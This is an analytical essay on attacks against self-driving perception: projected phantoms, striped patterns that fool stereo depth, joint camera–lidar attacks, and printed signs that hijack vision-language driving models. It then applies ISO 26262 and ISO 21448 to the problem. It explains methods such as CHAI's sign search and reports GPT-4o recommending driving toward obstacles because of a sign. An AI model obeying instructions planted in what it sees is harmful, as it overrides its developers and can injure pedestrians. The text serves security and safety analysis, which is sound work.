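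Nassi and colleagues popularized the name "phantoms" for such figures in 2020. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a projector showed false traffic signs to a vehicle's camera, and the vehicle treated them as real. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes later attacks that use electronic displays. A fake pedestrian or vehicle on a screen can trigger emergency braking, and a fake speed limit can make the car drive too fast. The same work describes AdvRoad, a method for designing posters that blend into the road surface but cause camera-based detectors to report an obstacle there.

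Lidar is good at exposing a phantom pedestrian because its laser pulses pass through the apparent figure and return from the wall or road behind. But not every car has lidar. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that Tesla deliberately leaves out lidar and radar and relies on several cameras.

### Stripes and stereo depth

Two cameras side by side can measure distance. A near object shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one, and the shift, called disparity, gives the distance:

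Z = fB / s

Here Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the disparity in pixels. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels.

The difficulty is finding the same point in both images. For each pixel in the left image, the software tries a range of shifts and keeps the one where the right image matches best. On a striped surface, several shifts match almost equally well. If the stripes in the example repeat every 10 pixels, or about 15 centimetres on the object, then shifts of 10, 20 and 30 pixels all look correct, although they correspond to distances of 30, 15 and 10 metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists repetitive patterns as a standard difficulty of stereo matching, so engineers have long known about the ambiguity. The recent work concerns whether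 someone can exploit it on a road.

University of Florida's September announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), describes how Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rates or distances. The team will present the study at a computer security conference in November.

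It also states that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a simple repeated pattern on a small patch, and the software estimated the distance as 7.1 metres when the true figure was 7. Repetition alone did not create enough ambiguity in so small an area, so the researchers then optimized the spacing within the pattern. The two results are compatible, since Rampazzi's team used a different pattern and may have tested different software, but they show that not every striped object will confuse every stereo camera.

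An attacker can do more with a larger pattern. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, covered the whole surface of an object with a texture that makes its estimated depth merge with the background. The paper's 2025 preprint reports that this led a complete perception system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the car brakes too late.

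The physical evidence for small patches is weaker. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) drove a ground robot towards two patches, stopped it two metres away and collected about 144 image pairs per test. The robot had no lidar, so the study compared the depth estimated under attack with another camera-based estimate rather than a measured distance.

Rampazzi stresses that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error with no attacker present. To fix the matching step, her team changed the conventional software to recognize repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. Both changes seem more likely to keep working than training a model on more pictures of stripes, because an attacker can always print a pattern that wasn't in the training set.

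### The arithmetic of two sensors

Suppose a car's camera and lidar each miss an object once in 1,000 frames. The chance that both miss it in the same frame is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

If the misses are independent, the second factor is still 1 in 1,000, and both sensors miss the object in one frame in a million. At ten frames a second with an object always in view, each sensor would miss it about once every 100 seconds, and both would miss it in the same frame about once every 28 hours. This reduction makes redundancy attractive, and developers may cite it as evidence in the safety case for a whole vehicle.

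Ordinary weather can break the assumption that sensors fail independently. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging* cites comparisons in which the share of valid lidar data fell to 40% in heavy rain and 20% in fog, while the share for stereo cameras was 70% in both. Suppose one frame in 100 is foggy, and each sensor misses the object in a tenth of foggy frames and in no others. Each sensor's average miss rate is 1 in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss once in 1,000,000 frames. But if the misses are independent within foggy frames, both sensors miss the object once in 10,000 frames, 100 times as often. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this, so engineers have to count the frames in which both fail.

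An attacker can push the second factor close to 1. If an object makes both sensors miss in 90% of the frames where it appears, it can appear in no more than about one frame in 900,000 if the overall rate is to stay below one in a million. The claim then depends almost entirely on how rarely people mount the attack.

An attack on the lidar alone is, in theory, much less damaging. While it lasts, the joint miss rate rises from one in a million to the camera's rate of 1 in 1,000. The camera protects the pedestrian only if the car brakes when the camera alone detects somebody. *SoK*, the survey that traces attacks through to collisions, similarly states that hiding an obstacle from the lidar leads to a crash if the lidar dominates the combined result and the attacker keeps up the attack.

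A car that brakes when either sensor reports an object will also brake for the false alarms of both. If each sensor reports a non-existent object once in 1,000 frames, the car would react to about two frames in 1,000. Requiring both sensors to agree would cut that to one in a million, again assuming their errors are independent, and would make the car ignore a projected phantom. But it would also let an attacker hide a pedestrian by disabling one sensor. Slowing down whenever the sensors disagree looks like a sensible compromise. An attacker could still hold up traffic, but would find it harder to cause a serious collision.

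Sato and colleagues are more pessimistic about combining sensors, calling it "far from being sufficient as a defense". Their main evidence is the Autoware crash, but the only obstacle detection they describe for that vehicle used lidar. The crash therefore shows what happens when a car depends on one sensor, and is weak evidence about a car whose camera can trigger the brakes independently. They also point out, correctly, that researchers have found ways to attack cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors too, but this does not establish that someone can attack all the sensors at once.

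A car may also have less redundancy than its number of sensors suggests. Stereo depth needs both cameras, so a fault in either one can corrupt the estimate. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo pair with one camera's optics scratched and the other's clean. Streaks of light from the scratch made the system report a surface about 2 metres ahead when the real one was 21 metres away. Different sensors can check each other only on things they both measure. A lidar can confirm that a pedestrian is on the crossing, but it cannot normally read a printed instruction beside the crossing, so it cannot check the camera's interpretation of the words.

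### Attacking camera and lidar together

The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues devised and Gupta and Passerone describe, defeats the cross-check between camera and lidar by keeping the two sensors consistent. A camera does not measure distance, so a car in its image could lie anywhere within a widening wedge of space called the frustum. Without having to interfere with the camera, the attacker uses a laser to place false lidar points inside the wedge that a real car already occupies. Both sensors then detect a car in the same direction, but the lidar detects it at the wrong distance. Hallyburton and colleagues evaluated the attack on three lidar-only designs and on five models that combine camera and lidar in three different ways.

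In 2021, Cao and colleagues attacked combined camera and lidar perception with a single object. Gupta and Passerone report that these physical attacks included 3D-printed objects. An object's shape affects both where lidar pulses bounce back and how its surface appears in a picture, so one well-chosen shape can mislead both detectors. The two misses then have the same cause, which violates the independence assumed when their probabilities are multiplied.

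Electromagnetic interference might be another shared cause. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that it can disturb a lidar's receiver, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even in products that have passed strict compatibility tests. Other researchers have disturbed cameras with interference, but a joint attack would have to affect both sensors at once.

Defenders of redundancy reply that such attacks are harder to mount, which is true of laser attacks. Sato and colleagues used an expensive roadside device that could follow only one lidar, and they assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. They argue that an attacker could run several devices at once but did not test this. Curran and colleagues likewise associate direct attacks on sensors with a stronger, better-resourced attacker. They describe defences that check lidar data for the "shadow" a hidden object leaves, but note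 that a capable attacker may cover it with false points.

The argument that such attacks are too difficult to be likely is weaker for a printed object. Designing a shape that fools both the camera and lidar detectors takes expertise and probably access to similar software, but it only has to be done once. Afterwards, anyone with the file and a suitable printer could make a copy and leave it in the road, without having to aim a laser or be there when a car arrives. A feasibility rating that covers only the original research effort would understate how common this attack might become.

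## Printed text that a driving model obeys

A printed sentence is even easier to copy than a shape that fools two detectors, and it may be enough to attack a car that uses a vision-language model. Stickers and false obstacles change what the software detects, while words in the camera's view can also change what a model decides to do about a scene it has detected correctly. Researchers have demonstrated this on road photographs, simulated drones and small robots, mostly with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The risk to a road car depends heavily on how much control the model has over the driving.

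### One stream for images and words

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the working of a vision-language model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here I is the camera image and p is the prompt, the text that the developer supplies, such as a question about what the car should do next. The vision encoder f_v converts the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and f_t does the same for the prompt. Both sets of vectors belong to the same mathematical space, so the language model f_l can process them together. It generates the answer y one word or part of a word at a time.

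If the image includes a placard, the vectors for that part of the image carry the meaning of its words, along with their colour and position. f_l receives these vectors as the same kind of input as the vectors for the developer's instructions. The model can often tell the two apart, because training may have taught it to give the prompt priority, but the formula includes no check on who wrote a piece of text. A conventional program can keep commands and data strictly separate, but this model has only a learned tendency to separate them, which can fail on some inputs.

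When someone plants an instruction in material that the model is only supposed to process, security researchers call the attack prompt injection. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested four models in *Reading Between the Pixels* and found that success rates differed widely between them. For every model, the success rate rose as the vectors representing the image came closer to those representing the same words typed.

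### Misreading and obeying

Text in a scene can cause two kinds of failure. In the first, the words give the model a false description of the scene. In one test, Burbano and colleagues used CloudTrack, a system that lets a drone search for a vehicle from a written description. They put a police label on a civilian car and asked the system to find a police patrol car. The model identified the civilian car as the patrol car.

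In the second failure, the model describes the scene correctly but still obeys the printed text. When the same researchers put a sign in front of a small robotic vehicle, GPT-4o's written answer mentioned the obstacle ahead and the danger of hitting it, but recommended driving forward because of the sign.

The boundary is not sharp, because GPT-4o also treated the sign as a hint that moving was safe and so had arguably misjudged the scene as well. The distinction still matters for testing, because comparing detected objects with the true ones would expose the mislabelled police car but not the decision to drive at the obstacle.

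### Searching for a sign that works

CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") is a method for designing such signs. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle or break into its computers, and can only put a sign or display in the camera's view. The attacker has no access to the model's internal workings but can send it pictures and read its answers, for instance through a commercial interface.

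This attacker can nevertheless query the same model that the vehicle uses and knows its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. That is plausible for a drone that runs an off-the-shelf model. A driverless taxi operator has less reason to publish its prompt and can restrict who queries the model, so a real attacker would probably know less.

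The attacker does not know exactly which picture the camera will take, so the sign has to work in many. The method looks for the sign π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

The function g places the sign in image Iᵢ, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for that image. Each term is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the images in which the attack succeeds. The sticker attack on sign classifiers also averaged over many views, but it needed full access to the classifier, while CHAI needs only the model's answers.

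The search has two stages. In the first, a separate language model proposes short phrases, and a program adds each phrase to the images and queries the target model. The separate model then uses the results to propose better phrases. In the second stage, an optimizer tries combinations of phrase and appearance, keeps the most successful ones and tries more like them. To keep the search small, the researchers limited the list to ten phrases and varied little besides wording and colour.

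Two plain signs show why the researchers thought a search was necessary. Each told a car to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, and the model correctly decided to stop both times. One of the signs succeeded after the researchers changed its colours but not its wording.

### Results on road images, drones and a small vehicle

The road tests used DriveLM, a research driving system built around a vision-language model. The model receives pictures from six cameras, three facing forward and three facing back. It then answers a series of questions about what is there, what will happen next and what the car should do. The last answer is a high-level action such as braking or turning. In one scenario, the car is stopped at a crossing while pedestrians walk across, and the attacker wants it to accelerate.

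Burbano and colleagues took road pictures from the nuScenes dataset, chose scenes in which a wrong action could cause a collision, and inserted the signs digitally. They ran DriveLM eleven times on each picture without a sign and took the most common answer as the normal action. With GPT-4o as the model, the sign produced the attacker's chosen answer 81.8% of the time on the pictures used to design it. The first three rows of the table give results on pictures not used to design the sign. InternVL is a smaller model that anyone can download.

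| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, road pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small vehicle, two sign positions | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

The sign clearly controlled GPT-4o's answers. It affected InternVL less than the result on road pictures suggests, because the model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present. The sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points.

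The 81.8% covers several target actions, including stopping and turning. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time with GPT-4o. Phrases from the same list still succeeded 66.2% of the time in a plain design, so much of the effect came from the wording. An engineer who puts up one or two home-made signs and sees the car stop has therefore learned little about how well it resists such attacks.

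In one DriveLM example, GPT-4o changed its answer from stopping to turning left while pedestrians were crossing, although it still identified them in its other answers. In another, a printed sign overrode a genuine stop sign. Signs in Chinese, Spanish, and mixed Spanish and English also worked, so a passer-by may not understand the instruction.

For the physical test, the researchers placed a second robotic vehicle in front of the first, so that the right command was to stop. They printed the signs and photographed the scene with the robot's own camera in different positions and light. The claim of at least 87% on a real vehicle comes from this test and applies only to GPT-4o. The figure appears to be the share of photographs that produced a command to proceed, not the share of drives that ended in a collision. The best evidence about consequences comes from a simulated drone that flew according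 to the model's answers. It always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the unsafe one in 92% of runs with a sign.

GPT-4o also told the small vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of the photographs that contained no sign. A vehicle that asked the model once a second and moved at the first "proceed" would have a 58% chance of driving at the obstacle within 20 seconds if the answers were independent. Successive answers about the same scene are probably not independent, but such a design would be unsafe even without an attack. A road car needs some check on the model's answer before acting on it.

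Burbano and colleagues did not test that check. They did not use a production car or any vehicle with an independent collision system that brakes for obstacles regardless of the planner's recommendation. They tested general-purpose models and left the effect of training against such attacks to later work. The results are good evidence that a printed sign can control a model's recommendation, but weak evidence about how often a complete car would act on it.

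### Attackers who know less

An earlier method, SceneTAP (2025), designs a separate attack for each picture, which assumes that the attacker knows what the camera will see. It uses a vision-language model to plan misleading text that suits its surroundings, and the text still works when printed and photographed. Burbano and colleagues adapted SceneTAP to their own tests. With GPT-4o, it made CloudTrack misidentify a car in 77% of pictures, compared with 92% for CHAI. In the landing test, it succeeded in 6%, compared with 73% for CHAI. The adaptation may explain part of the gap, since SceneTAP was designed to cause wrong descriptions of a scene, not to control a vehicle's decisions.

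When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing picture, the signs succeeded on 84% of those pictures, compared with 73% for a sign designed for many views. On new pictures, the success rate was 48% for the single-picture signs and 71% for the many-view sign. An attacker at a roadside would therefore do better with a sign designed for many views.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the prompt. Their attacker cannot query the system and has only public information about it, such as its name. They use a language model to generate about a hundred candidate instructions and choose the one that an openly available model reads most reliably at different sizes and angles. Another open model then estimates which parts of the scene are likely to influence the system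 most.

They tried the result on a small ground vehicle that had to navigate indoors and on an outdoor road surface. Across six models, the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of trials. Their measure is more lenient than Burbano and colleagues', because a trial counts as a success if the target word appears anywhere in the answer. The vehicle was also close to the text:

| Distance to the text | GPT-4o | Gemini 1 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B |
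|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 93% | 92% | 81% |
| 3 m | 82% | 76% | 50% |
| 4 m | 70% | 59% | 36% |
| 5 m | 36% | 17% | 5% |

With GPT-4o, a viewing angle of 60 degrees cut the attack's success rate to 12%, and strong blur cut it to 30%. Success also fell with distance because the words became too small to read. Larger lettering would work from farther away, so these results do not set a maximum range for the attack on a road. A car stopped at a crossing may also be close enough to read small text.

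Better models could be more vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher attack success rates to its better text recognition. Ling and colleagues suggest that poorer reading explains the lowest success rates in their simulations, 16% to 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was worse than the other models at reading text in pictures. If both are right, progress in reading will help attackers unless developers also train models to disregard orders found in a scene. These success rates are too old to show whether better reading or such training has the stronger effect in current models.

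### Text that delays the answer

Printed text can also make a model take longer to answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text they generate. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) looked for readable text that makes a model reason at unnecessary length.

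Han and colleagues scored the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer for signs that long reasoning would follow, and ran only the most promising candidates to the end. Testing every candidate in full would have been slow, because a successful text makes the model take a long time to answer. The researchers then inserted the four best texts into 3,000 road pictures not used in the search and measured the delay in three models.

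On average, every text slowed every model. The largest slowdown was 6.96 times, on Gemma 3, which the researchers had used to design the texts. The largest slowdowns on Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL were 3.11 and 2.24 times. Long but irrelevant text caused almost no delay, so the content of the text mattered more than its length. A printed text placed about two metres from a stationary indoor robot's camera caused slowdowns ranging from 2.03 times on Gemma 3 to 4.74 times on Kimi-VL.

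In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer when the picture contained irrelevant text and 47.7 seconds when it contained the designed text. A car at 36 km/h covers 82 metres in 8.2 seconds, so this model would be too slow to control the brakes even without an attack. Such delays are dangerous mainly when the car keeps moving while it waits for an answer. If the car stays stopped while it waits, the attack holds up traffic but doesn't endanger the pedestrian.

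Han and colleagues propose a time limit, after which the car switches to a simpler, safe response. They did not test this, but their search gives some reason to expect it to work. The score from the first 32 tokens correlated fairly strongly with the full delay (rank correlation 0.73), so software could stop many long answers early. A plain timer would stop the rest, provided the safe response doesn't depend on the same model.

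### A model that plans the car's path

Unlike GPT-4o, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models were built to drive. They are vision-language-action models, which produce a planned path as well as written reasoning. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in simulation. It changed the models' text input digitally and left the camera images alone, so its results do not show how a roadside sign would affect the models.

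The alterations kept the meaning of the text but changed its capitalization, scrambled words or added wrong characters. Faulty speech recognition in a car might produce similar errors. The first set of tests ran one altered text after another on a fixed scene until one worked. This changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning in up to 89% of cases. In the second set, the simulated car followed the model's planned path, and the model received only one randomly altered text at each step. The highest rates were 72% for pushing the car's path further off course and 62% for changing the reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5, which had additional training by trial and error, was more resistant, with corresponding rates of 48% and 44%.

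Few of these changes led to crashes. In the fixed scenes, changes that worsened Alpamayo 1's path raised the share of paths that hit something from about 10% to 16%, so counting every changed output as a crash would greatly exaggerate the danger.

Changes in the model's reasoning were only weakly related to changes in its path, and sometimes the reasoning or the path changed without the other. A developer therefore cannot rely on sensible written reasoning as evidence that the path is safe. The weak link is also a reason to be cautious about GPT-4o's explanation of why it followed the sign on the robot.

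The models also largely ignored malicious instructions when the text was free of errors. This is evidence that not every driving model follows instructions as readily as GPT-4o did. Training on driving may leave a model with little tendency to follow new instructions. But these instructions came through the text input, and a driving model might treat words on a road sign differently, because driving well depends on responding to signs.

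Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested a simple defence that puts the text in lower case, removes unusual characters and corrects words against a short list. It reduced the attack success rate against Alpamayo 1 from 83.6% to 42.8% on their overall measure of changed reasoning. The defence has no effect on text on a sign, because that text reaches the model through the camera and may be spelled perfectly.

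### Defences against text in the scene

Ling and colleagues tested two kinds of defence against text in the camera's view, each in a strict and a loose version. The first adds a warning to the prompt to ignore either all text in the surroundings (strict) or only text that is harmful or irrelevant to the task (loose). The second uses text-recognition software to find words in the picture and cover either all of them (strict) or only those on a prepared list (loose) before the picture reaches the model.

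All four defenses made the attack less successful. Covering all text worked best, and the loose versions let more attacks through. An attacker can get around the masking of listed words by choosing words that are not on the list. A warning in the prompt is weak because the model still has to choose which instructions to follow, and the attack targets that choice.

Covering all text would hide information a car needs, such as that a road is closed, that a lane is for buses, or that a limit applies only during school hours. The software could leave official signs visible and cover other text, but it would then need to recognize official signs reliably, and attackers can make false signs that production cars accept. Temporary signs at roadworks would also be hard to recognize, since many are improvised.

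Burbano and colleagues suggest filters, further training and methods with mathematical guarantees, but did not test them. They also discuss authentication, in which the vehicle would accept instructions only from parties it can identify. This works in a home with a few known users, but they argue that it fails on a public street, where a car may have to respond to a stranger directing traffic around an accident.

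They conclude that the vehicle must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. For a pedestrian crossing, a simpler rule may be enough: text can make the car more cautious but can never cancel a reason to stop, such as a detected pedestrian. The rule would have to sit outside the language model, in ordinary software that receives pedestrian detections directly, because another sign might otherwise cause the model to ignore it. None of these studies tested such an arrangement. With this rule, a prankster could still stop traffic with a sheet of paper, and a car might not follow a legitimate instruction to move.

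### Language models in road vehicles

None of these attack studies used a full-size road car, so they cannot show whether any car in service lets a language model control its motion. Published designs differ on this. In Waymo's, the language model only supplies hints, so it can influence the car's motion but cannot control it alone.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an open-source family for developing autonomous vehicles, goes further because the model itself plans the path. A developer could put an independent check between that path and the brakes, but the model's availability does not show whether carmakers have done so. DriveLM's model also chooses the action, but DriveLM is a research system.

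Ling and colleagues describe language models in driving mostly as auxiliary components that summarize scenes or answer questions, because they are too slow for safety-critical control. That fits Waymo's account and the long response times in the slowdown tests. Their role may change, since models are getting faster and Alpamayo was designed to produce driving paths.

Burbano and colleagues defend their use of off-the-shelf models by stating that commercial autonomous vehicles allow people to install such models, but they cite the architecture of PX4, a drone autopilot. This supports their choice for drones but not for cars. A carmaker's safety case should therefore state which outputs of the language model reach the planner and what can overrule them.

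### The command-sign example

In its exact form, the command-sign example has these conditions:

- A driverless car approaches a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights, in daylight and dry weather. It is travelling at 36 km/h and is 30 metres from the crossing. Nobody in the car can take over.
- A pedestrian is on the crossing, in the car's path. The car's detector reports the pedestrian correctly in every frame.
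- A printed sign beside the road tells the car to proceed. Somebody put it there deliberately, without touching the car or accessing its computers. It is not an official traffic sign.
- The car's vision-language model reads the words correctly, treats them as an instruction and recommends driving on. The car's planner receives that recommendation.
- Every component works as its developers designed it.

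The car should stop before the crossing and wait until the pedestrian is clear. The hazard is that it drives into the occupied crossing. Hard braking from this speed takes about seven metres, so the car has 2.3 seconds to start braking.

The example does not specify how the planner weighs the recommendation or whether an independent system, such as a collision check, can overrule it. If the planner follows the recommendation and nothing overrules it, only the pedestrian can prevent the collision.

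## ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 on faults and insufficiencies

The command-sign example leaves open whether anything in the car would overrule the language model. A carmaker has to settle that during development, and would first turn to the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It can easily identify the hazard using the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, but tracing it back to the sign is harder.

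### The crossing in a HARA

Engineers list hazards by what the vehicle might do. Kugler Maag explains that how a part was designed or made is irrelevant at this stage. Any team that asks what happens when a driverless car fails to brake will therefore write down "drives into an occupied crossing", even if it has never heard of printed commands.

Severity is S3, because a car at 36 km/h can cause injuries that the pedestrian may not survive. Controllability is C3, because nobody in the car can brake and the pedestrian learns too late that the car won't stop. The car could still stop by braking hard until it is about seven metres away, so the pedestrian cannot be sure before then that it won't. That leaves the pedestrian 0.7 seconds to get out of the way.

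Exposure depends on where the car operates. The vehicles in this table are only illustrations of the four classes.

| Exposure | Illustration | Sum of classes (S + E + C) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | Motorway lorry that hardly ever uses a street with crossings | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | ASIL A |
| E2, low | Airport shuttle with one quiet crossing on its route | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | ASIL B |
| E3, medium | Suburban minibus | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | ASIL C |
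| E4, high | Taxi in a city centre | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

If the engineers thought that most pedestrians could jump clear and chose C2 instead, every row would drop by one level, and the taxi would be rated ASIL C.

The sign's rarity does not affect the rating, because exposure covers only the driving situation. An analyst who instead rated how often "proceed" signs appear would assign the taxi E1 and get ASIL A, three levels too low. A correct HARA gives this hazard ASIL D, the strictest rating, for a city taxi, whatever its cause.

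### A search for faults

The HARA leads to a safety goal, for instance that the car must not enter a crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The goal applies whatever the cause, so a collision caused by the sign would violate it just as one caused by a brake failure would.

When engineers work out what could violate the goal, they look for systematic failures and random hardware failures, because ISO (2018) places these within the scope of functional safety. They may find that a memory error could delete the pedestrian from the list of detected objects, or that a programming mistake could delay the braking command. ASIL D requires them to search thoroughly and protect against what they find. But even a perfect search for faults will miss the sign, because the sign works on a car that has no faults.

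ISO (2022) acknowledges this limit in the introduction to ISO 21448. The ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers faults that make the car deviate from it. If the developers intended the planner to follow the language model's advice, a car that follows bad advice has not deviated from its intended functionality.

Obeying a placard could be classed as a systematic fault, caused by a mistake in the specification. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies can be interpreted this way but notes that they need different measures. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which models how errors in AI components lead to dangerous driving, similarly places component insufficiencies within both standards but considers ISO 26262's coverage of those in AI components inadequate. Code reviews and hardware tests can confirm that a neural network's arithmetic runs correctly, but not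 that the network will disregard a placard.

ISO 26262 might still protect the pedestrian indirectly. To guard against faults in the planner, a developer could add an independent collision check that brakes for every detected pedestrian. The same check would stop the car in front of the sign. But this protection depends on a design choice made for another reason. The developer could instead guard against planner faults by running two identical planners and comparing their outputs, which would match because both planners would receive the same bad recommendation.

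A low rating for one component can also keep engineers from looking at it closely. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a driver-assistance feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the feature can switch on where the driver still needs to steer. In their HARA, they rated this QM, below ASIL A, because the driver remains responsible for the car. In a separate SOTIF assessment of the same feature, they found a hazard that needed further work, rated S2 for severity and C2 for controllability. (By the ASIL table, S2 and C2 give QM only at exposure E1 or E2, so the QM rating also seems to depend on the situation being uncommon.) A language model that only supplies "hints" could easily be rated QM too, which would discourage engineers from examining what a bad hint might do.

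### The chain from sign to collision

ISO 21448 models how an accident can arise in a car without faults. A triggering condition in the scene activates a functional insufficiency in some element of the system. The element then produces a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates the chain with a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends (the insufficiency). This does not matter on a straight road, but when a slower vehicle is ahead on a bend (the triggering condition), the radar detects it late.

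In the command-sign example, the sign is the candidate triggering condition, the language model's tendency to follow it is the insufficiency, and the recommendation to drive on is the wrong output. ISO calls an insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. If the planner always follows the recommendation, the model's insufficiency is single-point. If a collision check can overrule the recommendation, the insufficiency is multiple-point, because the car drives on only when the check also has an insufficiency, such as ignoring pedestrians who are standing still.

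### The ISO 21448 process, step by step

ISO arranges the work in nine clauses, from specification to the car's operation on the road. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the industry standards association ASAM, describes the process as highly iterative, so the team returns to an earlier step if it finds a problem late.

The developers first describe what the car should do, including the role of the language model. They then identify hazards much as in a HARA, but according to Abbaspour and colleagues, the SOTIF evaluation uses only severity and controllability. A hazard above class 0 on both goes forward even if the driving situation is rare, so the crossing clearly qualifies.

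The team also sets acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for this, and the choice affects whether the car's vulnerability to the sign is acceptable. One principle is that the automated car should be at least as safe overall as the system it replaces, typically a competent human driver. Almost no human driver would obey a placard and drive at a pedestrian, but a car with this weakness could still pass by having fewer ordinary crashes. Another principle requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. This is stricter here because a software rule that stops text from cancelling a reason to brake would probably take little effort to add.

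**Insufficiencies and triggering conditions.** Next, the team looks for weaknesses in the planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and for conditions that could activate them. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) examines STPA, a method the standard suggests for this step, which looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. Asking why the planner might command "proceed" at an occupied crossing would lead the team to the language model's recommendation, and then to what the model reads. The team could miss the sign if it listed only familiar sensor problems, such as fog and low sun.

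If the car's response is unacceptable, the developers modify the system. They could improve it by adding the rule about text, or restrict it by making the car ignore the language model's advice near crossings. The standard also mentions handing over authority, which doesn't help when nobody in the car can take over.

**Known and unknown scenarios.** Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, summarize how the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

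| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. A scenario's area depends on what the development team knows as well as what is on the road. For a team that has never considered printed commands, the scenario with the sign is in area 3. Once an engineer reads the research by Burbano and colleagues, the scenario moves to area 2, and the team can test the car's response on a track. If the modified car stops every time, the scenario moves to area 1.

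Nobody can list the scenarios in area 3, so the team has to argue that the car encounters them rarely enough. The team turns each acceptance criterion into a validation target. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours with no hazardous behaviour.

Suppose the target is less than one failure in a million approaches to an occupied crossing. If the approaches are independent, the team needs about three million without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. If "proceed" signs stand at one crossing approach in ten million, about three in four test programmes of that size would include no such sign. A car that obeyed every such sign could therefore pass, and its true failure rate from signs would be one tenth of the target limit.

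**Monitoring in use.** The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on how the manufacturer monitors for and resolves SOTIF incidents after release. For the sign, a fleet operator could record every time the language model recommended proceeding while the detector reported a pedestrian ahead. These records would reveal the weakness without an accident if something else stopped the car, but in a car without that protection, the first record might be of a collision.

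### Exclusions in the scope

So far the ISO 21448 process seems to fit the sign well. But the standard's published scope excludes "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use" (feature abuse).

Feature abuse is probably the smaller obstacle. The 2021 draft from ISO gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the software that checks for hands on the wheel. An earlier specification, ISO (2019), used the term for intentional alterations to the system's operation. Both concern people who use the car or tamper with it, and the person who puts up a sign does neither. If that person wants to hurt somebody, the sign is not "misuse" in the standard's sense either, because the definition excludes use of the system with the intention to cause harm. The sign could still be a triggering condition, because some triggering conditions,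 such as fog, are not misuse.

The exclusion of cybersecurity threats is more serious, and ISO broadened it after the 2021 draft. The draft's scope excluded only "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities", so an engineer could argue that a placard exploits a weakness in judgement rather than a security vulnerability. The final wording excludes cybersecurity threats whether or not they exploit a vulnerability, and the standard does not include "cybersecurity threat" among its defined terms.

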